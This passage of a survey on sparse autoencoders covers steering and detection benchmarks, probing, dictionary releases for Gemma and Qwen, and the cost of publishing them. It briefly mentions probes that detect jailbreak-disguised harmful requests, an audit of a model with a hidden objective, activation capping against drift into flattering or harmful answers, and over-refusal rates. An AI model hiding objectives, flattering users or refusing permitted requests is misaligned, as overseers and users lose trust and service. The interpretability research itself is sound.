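In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma Scope's SAEs with about a dozen other methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and making a model write about it. They tested two layers each in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's explanations, so every concept already had a latent that supposedly represented it.

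GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept, and Gemma's ordinary answers served as texts without it. The training set had 144 texts per concept, which cost less than one cent to generate. The detection test also included harder cases, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense.

In the steering test, each method had to bring the concept into Gemma's answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated three things from 0 to 2: whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The total is a harmonic mean:

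steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. An excellent answer that never mentions the concept therefore earns nothing, and neither does one that repeats the concept's name without answering. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five instructions and measured the score on five others. These are averages over both models and all layers:

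| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its explanation | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

The difference of averages is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains one direction to both detect and steer. They had an interest in its success, but the SAEs also lost to methods invented by other researchers.

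In the two SAE rows, choosing the latent with the 144 training texts instead of relying on its explanation raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the best method. The dictionaries usually contained a suitable latent, but Neuronpedia's explanations often pointed to the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a latent could score this well by responding to a few telltale words.

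Detection got much harder when the concept was rare, as it would be when monitoring a chatbot. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so about 1% of the texts contained it. At layer 10 of the 2B model, the F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.28 for the SAE latent and from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of averages.

Choosing better latents did not improve steering. The SAE latents did steer better than the probes, which were among the best detectors but the worst at steering. A direction can separate two sets of texts well even if the model makes little use of it when generating text. The 2B model had no chat dictionaries, but that doesn't explain the poor scores either, because SAE steering was about as weak on the 9B model, which had them.

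### What better labels can fix

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on Neuronpedia's explanations. They replaced these with the tags that users gave their own questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and checked how well this predicted each tag. They excluded tags with too few posts, as well as latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

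They tested these latents on Gemma 2 9B with AxBench's scoring and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly picked latents, labeled with Neuronpedia's explanations, did about as badly as before. The method also worked at layer 17, which they had not used to tune it.

Part of the improvement came from finding better latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen went back to Neuronpedia's explanations for both their chosen latents and random ones, the chosen latents still steered better. Some latents therefore steer well, but 50 latents are only 0.04% of a dictionary of 131,072, and a typical one may still steer badly.

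The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench, not from a test on the new labels. Those labels are tags such as "baseball", which are probably easier to work into an answer than many of Neuronpedia's explanations. Prompting also improved on the new labels and still beat the SAEs, so LoRA might have improved too.

The method also needs labelled data, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they find concepts without it. Someone with the same tagged posts could steer with a difference in average activations for each tag, without a dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test this on their tags, so it is unclear how much the latents added. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

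### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

If latents with clear explanations were also more useful, people could choose dictionaries by their interpretability scores. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 90 SAEs with 16K latents each, across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They used SAEBench to score interpretability by how often a language model can tell from an explanation whether a text activates the latent. They used AxBench to score steering on 100 latents from each dictionary.

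They compared every pair of dictionaries and counted how often the more interpretable one also steered better. The two scores agreed for about 65% of pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.30), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was highest, at about 77%, for the sparsest dictionaries. These had an L0 of 50, meaning 50 latents active per token on average, which is close to what most of the large suites offer. With more than 500 active latents per token, there was no clear relationship.

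To find the latents that steer best, Wang and colleagues then turned up each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing latents that caused large changes raised steering scores by an average of 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among these latents, interpretability no longer predicted how well they steered.

### One latent or one word

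In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) found that SAEs usually beat the difference of averages at getting the base versions of Gemma 2 to work through math problems step by step. Xie looked for latents that were active when the prompt contained worked examples and inactive when it didn't, then steered with one of them. Constant steering made Gemma write "Since Since Since", so Xie steered strongly at first and reduced the strength over the first few tokens.

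Xie noticed that the steered models tended to begin their answers with a particular word, and tried simply adding that word to the prompt. GSM8K and SVAMP are collections of school mathematics problems, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | 2B, GSM8K | 2B, SVAMP | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5.8 | 39.6 | 22.3 | 64.7 |
| Difference of averages | 12.1 | 40.3 | 53.4 | 54.5 |
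| One SAE latent | 16.8 | 42.2 | 49.1 | 68.6 |
| One added word ("Since" for 2B, "to" for 9B) | 16.4 | 42.7 | 48.7 | 67.5 |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.2 | 48.3 | 69.6 | 80.6 |

Steering with the latent did better than steering with the difference of averages in three of the four columns, but it performed hardly any differently from a single word. It seems to have worked mainly by getting the model to start its answer the right way. Worked examples in the prompt did far better than either kind of steering.

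On formatting tasks with the 9B chat model, the best method depended on the task. The difference of averages produced valid JSON 98% of the time, compared with 67% for adding the word "JSON" and 44% for the best latent. For writing in capitals, a latent succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 70% for a plain instruction and 66% for the difference of averages. Neuronpedia's explanation of that latent is about rules and conditions in user agreements, so a search of the explanations for capital letters would not have found it.

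### Probes with few, noisy or unbalanced labels

SAEs seemed likely to help most when good labels are scarce. A probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, and with only ten examples it can easily fit chance patterns in the data. If a dictionary has already isolated the relevant concept, a probe on a few of its latents should need fewer examples and fit less of the noise.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets, with yes-or-no questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma Scope and repeated the core experiments with Llama Scope. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared it with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations.

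To test whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods, they chose the best method for each dataset on validation data and measured it on separate test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. Using separate data for the choice avoids counting lucky wins, which are common when somebody tries many dictionaries on the same test.

With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe looked best on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including it slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then made the task harder in three ways:

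- They cut the training data to between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.

The SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any setting. In the flipped-label setting, the validation data was also corrupted, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

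The SAE probes also generalized worse to unfamiliar data. In one dataset, the task is to detect whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent fired on the English phrase but not at all on the French one, although its explanation, "mentions of living rooms", does not specify a language. Removing latents that looked irrelevant helped on two of three such datasets, but recovered only a small part of the loss.

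In an earlier test by Anthropic, SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary probes. That test used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to Anthropic's method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only one token. Adding a probe that learns which tokens to attend to reduced the SAE share to 8.7%.

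*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising early results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers looked for a stronger baseline, even though they had really wanted SAEs to win. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two of Gemma Scope's developers, were among the researchers, which makes the negative result more credible.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that better training methods had not solved the problem. They tested SAEBench's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which cover eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

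### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test, in which they tried to detect harmful user requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak. They expected a probe built from a few latents to capture the essential concepts and therefore work better on new kinds of request.

The training set contained 4,046 requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests had jailbreaks attached, and some had instructions that made them harmless, such as asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 requests in the final test came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and different harmless instructions, such as asking for synonyms.

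An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did not fit the training data well. An SAE probe using about 20 latents was almost perfect on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

Smith and colleagues suspected that the dictionaries lacked concepts specific to chat, since Google had trained them on ordinary text formatted as user prompts. Training them further on real conversations closed about half the gap. The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. This lowered the probe's score by only about 0.002 on familiar requests, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The dictionary had therefore lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent in a new form, which no choice of latents could recover.

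That is probably only part of the explanation. "Harmful intent" may combine many concepts and depend on what the data's labellers considered harmful, so even a perfect dictionary might not represent it with a small set of latents. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their original argument, because a dictionary may represent misleading patterns as clearly as relevant ones. The results contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to put less work into SAEs.

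### Alibaba's practical uses

The team behind *Qwen-Scope* argues that dictionaries can help people build models as well as study them. Its evidence varies a lot in quality:

| Use | What the team compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Nothing | Two successful examples |
| Finding redundant benchmarks | Full tests of 26 model checkpoints, but no other cheap method | Rank correlation of 0.85 |
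| Detecting toxic text | No trained classifier | F1 above 0.90 in English |
| Writing safety training data | The same number of real or untargeted synthetic examples | 77.75% accuracy, against 71.75% and 72% |
| Preventing unwanted switches to Chinese (1.7B model) | Ordinary fine-tuning and two other training methods | 0.22% of answers, against 0.81%, 0.66% and 0.53% |
| Preventing endless repetition | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Much less repetition at three model sizes |

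In one steering example, the team weakened a Chinese-language latent to stop a model from mixing Chinese into an English answer. In the other, it strengthened a latent for classical Chinese to change the style of a story. The team did not try prompting the model for either change, the obvious alternative after AxBench.

For benchmarks, the team recorded which latents fired on the last token of each question. If adding questions soon stops producing new latents, the benchmark is probably repetitive, and a small sample should rank models about as well as the whole. This could save a lot of computing. On 17 benchmarks, the latent-based measure of repetition agreed well with one based on real test results. However, both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, so a benchmark's size may explain some of the agreement. The team mentions exceptions, including a benchmark of 1,319 questions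 that was more repetitive than one of 3,000, but did not test whether size or word overlap predicts the results as well as latents do.

The toxicity detector flags a text if any of a few chosen latents fires anywhere in it. Choosing the latents requires labelled examples, although the team presents the detector as a classifier that needs no training. A tenth of the original examples gave about 99% of the performance. The team doesn't compare the detector with a logistic regression trained on the same examples, which Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest would do at least as well. A better argument for the latents is that a person can see which one fired, and on which word.

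The safety-data experiment has a much stronger design. The team looked for safety-related latents that the existing training data never activated, had a language model write prompts to match the latents' explanations, and kept only the prompts that activated them. Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 4,000 of these examples and 4,000 real ones was nearly as accurate as when fine-tuned on 120,000 real ones, which gave 78.75% accuracy. All of the gain over untargeted synthetic data came from answering more harmless requests. The model wrongly refused 20.5% of these instead of 36%, but harmful requests succeeded 24% of the time instead of 20%.

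To prevent language switching, the team added a penalty during fine-tuning whenever latents for the unwanted language became too active. The penalty worked best on the 1.7B model. On the 8B model, it reduced switches to Chinese from 0.96% to 0.66% of answers, hardly better than the 0.70% that both alternatives achieved. For Korean, it still had a clear advantage, at 0.07% compared with 0.22% for the better alternative.

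Endless repetition is so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning seldom penalizes it, so the team steered one answer in each group into repeating itself. It had first tried using latents to produce better answers, but steering could not supply correct reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent, problems that don't matter when the answer is meant to be bad.

These two training fixes are among the best practical results for released dictionaries. But both use a latent only as a direction, for a language in one case and repetition in the other, and a difference between average activations could also supply that direction. The team did not try this, or try making repetitive answers by copying a sentence many times.

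### Searching for something nobody has labelled

In most of these tests, the researchers could name the property and collect examples of it. This favours probes, because a probe can use any direction in the activations, while a dictionary offers a fixed list of directions learned for another purpose. Limiting a probe to that list helps only when it stops the probe from learning spurious patterns in the data, which it rarely did in practice. But someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a model or dataset can't train a probe for it or ask about it in a prompt.

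The clearest successes of this kind came when the two probing teams found faults in their own data. Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful examples were all instructions, and only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the dictionary helped them build the probes that outperformed it. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem using only probes, unless they had read through the data.

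Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One latent separated the two quite well, with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space.

The researchers also found errors in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent often fired on ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent matched the vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe did. This makes sense because the probe was trained on the faulty labels, while the latent's direction was learned without any labels.

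Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that an ordinary probe could have revealed both problems. Many of the sentences on which the probe for grammaticality disagreed with CoLA's labels were ungrammatical too. When they ran the probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, about as much as Neuronpedia uses for its dashboards, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they ran these checks after learning from the latents what to look for, so the results don't show that someone using only probes would have thought to check.

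Latents still have the advantages they had in the persona study. Their dashboards already exist, and they split a difference between two datasets into separate parts. The dictionary doesn't have to come from the model to be trained. Smith and colleagues suggest using Gemma 2's dictionaries to check data for a larger model, since the faults are in the data.

There is less evidence that the dictionaries help find unknown problems inside a model. The strongest probably comes from work on misaligned personas, where explanations helped researchers pick out latents that caused bad behaviour far more often than random ones did. Smith and colleagues are also hopeful about using SAEs to investigate mysterious failures, and point to an Anthropic experiment in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. In that experiment, however, searching the training data by meaning, which needs no dictionary,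 also worked well.

An open-ended search can also find only what the dictionary contains. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance. SAEs may recover a larger or smaller share of the features in real language models, but a search that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model contains nothing suspicious.

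## How long does a release stay useful?

A dictionary fits the activations of one model, and developers replace their models often. Google has released three generations of Gemma since mid-2024, according to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first Gemma Scope five weeks after Gemma 2 came out, but the next suite took much longer.

| Model | Model released | Dictionaries released | Supplier | Delay |
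|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 | 31 July 2024 | Google DeepMind | 34 days |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | Google DeepMind | 282 days |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | June 2026 | David Chanin | Two to three months |

The first suite probably came out so quickly because Google could start work before Gemma 2 was public. The second covers more models, and McDougall and colleagues say it was harder to engineer, especially the dictionaries that span several layers.

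Gemma Scope covered the newest Gemma generation for 224 days, until Gemma 3 appeared, and Gemma Scope 2 did so for 104 days, until Gemma 4. Chanin and colleagues expected Neuronpedia to finish the web pages for Gemma Scope 2 by 14 February 2026, 47 days before Gemma 4 appeared.

By July 2026, Google had not released a suite of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4. Its Hugging Face collections included Gemma 4 and Gemma Scope 2 but nothing newer for interpretability. Chanin had by then trained some sparse autoencoders for three Gemma 4 models, including one with 131K latents at layer 30 of the 31B model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page dates them to June, and the weights are in the repository of Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia. The pages were basic at first, and in June Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* did not let visitors search with their own text.

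Adam Kruger independently trained a dictionary for each of the 31B model's 60 layers. His *60 Layers of Interpretability* describes 43,008 latents per layer. Two language models labelled 50 latents in each layer, or 3,000 of about 2.6 million in total.

An old dictionary still works on the model it was made for, and many questions about language models don't require a recent model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, but researchers were still training new dictionaries on it in 2026. Age matters more when the question is about something the old model can't do. For example, Gemma 4 handles audio and accepts texts of up to 256,000 tokens (Seroter, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*). Gemma 2's dictionaries don't help researchers study how it does either.

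### From base models to chat models

Developers also change a model after its first training, most often to turn a base model into a chat model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, tested whether a dictionary remains accurate after this change. They trained one dictionary on the base version of Mistral-7B and one on its chat version, each with about 131,000 latents at layer 16. They then tried both dictionaries on both models:

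| Dictionary trained on | Tested on | L0 | Increase in prediction loss | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 52.6% |

The dictionary trained on the base model damaged the chat model's predictions only slightly more than the one trained on the chat model itself, although it used more latents and captured less of the variance. Transfer from the chat model to the base model was clearly worse.

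These results exclude unusually large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start-of-text marker and at line breaks. The transferred dictionaries reconstructed these activations so badly that the errors spread to the rest of the text. Transfer also worked on a small Qwen model but failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual during chat training. Users therefore have to test transfer on each new pair of models.

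Kissane and colleagues fixed the problem of large activations by training the base Mistral dictionary for another 5 million tokens on the chat model's activations. The adapted dictionary matched a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and had a lower L0. By the formula and prices used earlier, this extra training would cost less than a dollar. They did not check whether the adapted latents were as easy to interpret.

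Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar comparison for Gemma Scope, using 1,024 responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base dictionaries raised the prediction loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model, but reconstructed the activations noticeably worse. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next token.

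If so, the loss figures make transfer look more reliable than it is for safety research. A feature that marks a request as harmful might barely change the average prediction and still be what a researcher wants to find. This fits Smith and colleagues' finding that further training on real conversations improved their SAE probe. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many behaviours of interest first arise during fine-tuning.

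He et al. tested 64 of Llama Scope's residual-stream dictionaries on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, using about 4,000 conversations. Only the two at the last layer did significantly worse than on the base model. The wider dictionary at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.090 on the chat model, compared with 0.162 on the base model. They caution that this doesn't mean it fits the chat model better, since predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors. They had no dictionaries trained on the chat model for comparison, so the test can't show what the base ones miss.

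Longer texts caused less trouble. Llama Scope trained its dictionaries on passages of at most 1,024 tokens, then tested the layer-15 dictionaries on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last eighth of each document, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55.

Kissane's results also informed Gemma Scope 2's chat dictionaries, but McDougall and colleagues adapted these on the chat models' own responses instead of ordinary text. This addresses the worry that the dictionaries would miss chat features, though starting from the base latents may still make entirely new features harder to learn.

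Old dictionaries may also reduce the compute needed to train new ones for a different model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a linear map, plus an offset, between the residual streams of a small and a large model. Using this map to initialize the large model's SAE from the small model's cut training compute by up to 50%. Gemma 3's dictionaries might similarly serve as a starting point for Gemma 4's, but a new generation can differ in design and training data as well as size.

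### Same data, different latents

A second dictionary trained on the same model and text will contain partly different latents. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in this seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

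By this test, two dictionaries with 32K latents for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131K latents, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the others. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 on a detection test, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with in another dictionary was 0.10.

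A larger experiment gives a more reassuring picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16K latents each on one layer of GPT-2. An average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They also compared types of dictionary, calling a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%:

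| Type | L0 | Variance captured | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older ReLU design gives the most repeatable latents but the worst reconstruction. Google's JumpReLU is more stable than TopK but slightly less accurate. These rates are probably too favourable for the large suites, because Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less. The two studies' results also differ partly because Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents by decoder direction alone.

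Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents mattered much less to the model than the stable ones. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Different runs place unstable latents in much the same region of the activation space but divide that region differently, so these latents are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 80 features had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. Any two non-parallel directions can describe a plane, so each run can settle on a different pair.

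Public weights are useful partly because a retrained dictionary might not contain the same latents. When Chanin and colleagues describe latent 6510 at layer 3 of a Gemma Scope dictionary, anyone can load that latent and check it. But a claim about Gemma itself needs more support, especially a claim that the model lacks some concept, because training the dictionary with another seed might have produced a latent for that concept.

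Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so researchers can't use the suite to check whether a result depends on the seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers, which would make the layers look more alike than they are. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at the four layers that have further variants, so researchers can repeat an important result there with a different seed.

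Developers could also combine runs trained from different seeds before publishing. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It captured almost as much variance as an ordinary one. This method requires several training runs per site, but Gemma Scope already used about five for each width to offer different levels of sparsity. It might have been a better reference if it had used some of those runs for more seeds instead of more sparsity levels.

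### Neuronpedia's newer methods

In October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed three newer methods ahead of circuit tracing and Gemma Scope 2. All three came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme.

According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the Jacobian lens shows which concepts a model "holds in mind" at each token. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how much small changes in one vector alter another. The method presumably uses it to estimate an activation's effects on the model's later output.

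The Assistant Axis is a direction in a model's activations that tracks how far the model has moved from its usual assistant character. Activation capping limits movement along this direction and is meant to stop the model from drifting into harmful or flattering answers. Neuronpedia's demonstration compares Llama 3.3 70B with and without the cap. Chanin and colleagues say the cap can still fail.

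A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses one language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences and a second to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The match between the rebuilt and original activations gives a score for the description. Lin and Chanin warn that NLAs can confabulate, meaning they produce fluent but wrong descriptions.

NLAs and the Assistant Axis don't need SAEs. Neither does a Jacobian, which can be computed from the language model. But NLAs can help people use SAEs. When Lin and Chanin passed the directions of SAE latents to the first half of an NLA, it sometimes produced reasonable labels at a lower cost than a leading language model would. They don't know why this works.

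The new methods won't necessarily stay useful longer than dictionaries, because an NLA, like a dictionary, has to be trained on a particular model's activations. In May 2026 Neuronpedia offered NLAs for one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, when Gemma 4 had already been out for six weeks.

Neuronpedia's home page is a poor guide to what researchers use, because new collaborations get the top places and Anthropic is one of the site's supporters. But the site's blog posts in spring 2025 were largely about SAEs and their explanations, while its main announcements in 2026 have mostly been about other methods.

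### Does the platform outlast the weights?

Neuronpedia presents itself as a service that handles hosting, tools and sharing so that researchers can do research. The site's recent history supports this, as an interface built for one method has proved useful for several others. The steering page now runs the Assistant Axis as well as latents, and the API serves NLAs. Visitors can also browse 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models and over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, none of which require a dictionary.

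Keeping a feature browser useful takes constant work, whereas a file of weights on Hugging Face needs almost none. In January 2026 Neuronpedia was running several models on nnsight, a library from another research group. By the end of August it had its own replacement, interp-engine. Decode Research published the sixth major version of SAELens with a guide to updating old code, so SAELens users had work to do too.

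The cost is modest compared with that of a large suite. At the $250,000 a year that Lin requested in 2024, four years of Neuronpedia would cost $1 million, which is within the range estimated above for Gemma Scope's compute and storage alone. The site now lists about 35 releases, so each would cost under $30,000. The real figure is probably higher because the site has grown a lot since the request.

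Shared tools therefore look like the safer long-term investment, because they can support the next model or method. But they need funding every year. If it stopped, live tests and steering would end when the servers shut down, while anyone with a copy of Gemma 2 and its dictionaries could keep using them.

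## How can the return be calculated, and what have the developers concluded?

In the narrowest financial sense, a suite is worth publishing if it saves other people more than it cost. Let F be the fixed cost of the release, C the cost of training one's own dictionaries for a project, m the cost of using the published ones instead, and N the number of projects that would otherwise have trained their own. The release saves money if

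N × (C − m) > F

so the break-even number of projects is F / (C − m). The experiments cost the same either way, so m covers only the time it takes to find, load and check the published dictionaries. The examples below assume one hour at $100.

### Projects that would have trained their own

Gemma Scope is the only suite with enough published figures for this calculation. By the estimates above, its compute and storage cost between $350,000 and $2 million, not counting staff. F and C both depend on the price of a chip-hour, so the low value of F goes with the low value of C, and the high value of F with the high value of C.

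| What each project needs | C | Break-even N |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary with 131K latents for Gemma 2 9B | $500 to $1,000 | 875 to 2,200 |
| A 16K transcoder at each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B | $600 to $1,200 | 700 to 1,800 |
| A 131K residual-stream dictionary at each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B | $9,000 to $18,000 | 40 to 110 |
| The same for all three sites at every layer of Gemma 2 9B | $26,000 to $53,000 | 14 to 38 |

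The last two rows assume that the researchers train all the dictionaries during a single pass through the model. Over two years of use, 875 projects would be more than one a day, which is implausible for a small field. The 14 to 38 projects in the last row would be one every three to seven weeks, which is much more plausible.

A project can need every layer and still be inexpensive. Circuit tracing on Gemma 2 2B needs a transcoder at all 26 layers, but the model is so small that the full set costs about as much as one wide dictionary for the 9B model. Much of the known circuit-tracing work used the 2B model, so that work saved far less than the last two rows suggest.

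A real suite has some users who need every site and layer of a model and others who need only one dictionary. At the low prices, ten projects of the first kind on the 9B model and about 230 of the second would together cover the cost.

Labour changes these numbers a lot. Neel Nanda's donor page on Manifund lists $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on improving SAEs, or about $9,000 to $14,000 a month. Suppose that training one dictionary takes a week of work at this rate, that covering every layer and site takes a month, and that Google's staff cost $1.2 million, as assumed earlier. The release would then break even after about 600 to 800 projects that each need one dictionary, or about 45 that each need every layer and site. The least certain assumption is the week of work per dictionary. Free training software may have cut it to a day or two for someone with experience,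 while a beginner could easily take a month.

Cheaper training would not make sharing more worthwhile by this measure, because it lowers C along with F. If Google's costs and everyone else's fell by half, the hour spent loading a published dictionary would still cost $100, so the lowest break-even for a single dictionary would rise from 875 to about 1,170.

The larger problem is that nobody knows N for any suite. N counts only the projects that would have paid for training. By this measure, a student who would have paid at most $200 for a dictionary gained at most $200 from the free one, even if training it would have cost $1,000.

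### When the alternative was a probe or a prompt

Many users would never have trained a dictionary, and would have done better not to. If a probe or a prompt could have answered the question, the training cost they avoided is irrelevant. What matters is whether the dictionary gave a better answer, or one that they could not have had otherwise:

gain = (value of the answer with the dictionary) − (value of the best answer without it) − (m − p)

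where p is the cost of the simpler method. C does not appear at all.

Suppose 50 projects use every layer and site of the 9B model, at the low prices. In 45 of them, the researchers want to detect or steer a concept they have already named, and a simpler method would have worked just as well for about the same money. In the other five, the researchers need dictionaries and would have trained their own.

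| | Compared with training dictionaries | Compared with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 45 projects on named concepts | $1.17 million | $0 |
| 5 projects that need dictionaries | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Cost of the suite | −$350,000 | −$350,000 |
| Result | $950,000 saved | $220,000 lost |

A single discovery could also turn the loss in the table into a gain. A researcher who could never have afforded to train a dictionary might use the free one to find a dangerous fault in a widely used model, one that nobody had thought to train a probe for. This project would add nothing to N, because the researcher would not have trained anything. But a discovery worth more than $220,000 would outweigh the loss, and one worth more than $350,000 would pay for the whole suite by itself.

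The case for dictionaries therefore depends heavily on discoveries of this kind. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the fullest published argument that SAEs are good at making them. They point out that researchers supplied the concept in the tests where SAEs lost, such as detecting basketball players or steering a model towards a topic, but that SAEs succeeded when the task was to find the concept, such as what makes people click on news headlines. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks, and a dictionary offers a long list of candidates to check.

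This distinction fits most of the evidence, including the faults that researchers found in their own data by using latents. But it doesn't show that public suites were a good investment. Neither of the main successes that Peng and colleagues describe depended on a published suite. The headline study used dictionaries trained on the headlines themselves, and Anthropic did its circuit tracing on its own model. SAEs also face competition in discovery. In an online discussion of Google DeepMind's results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, listed three tasks on which SAEs had first looked like the best method until somebody found a simple rival. Someone replying to Marks added that it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods without a large up-front cost.

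### Why Google DeepMind cut back

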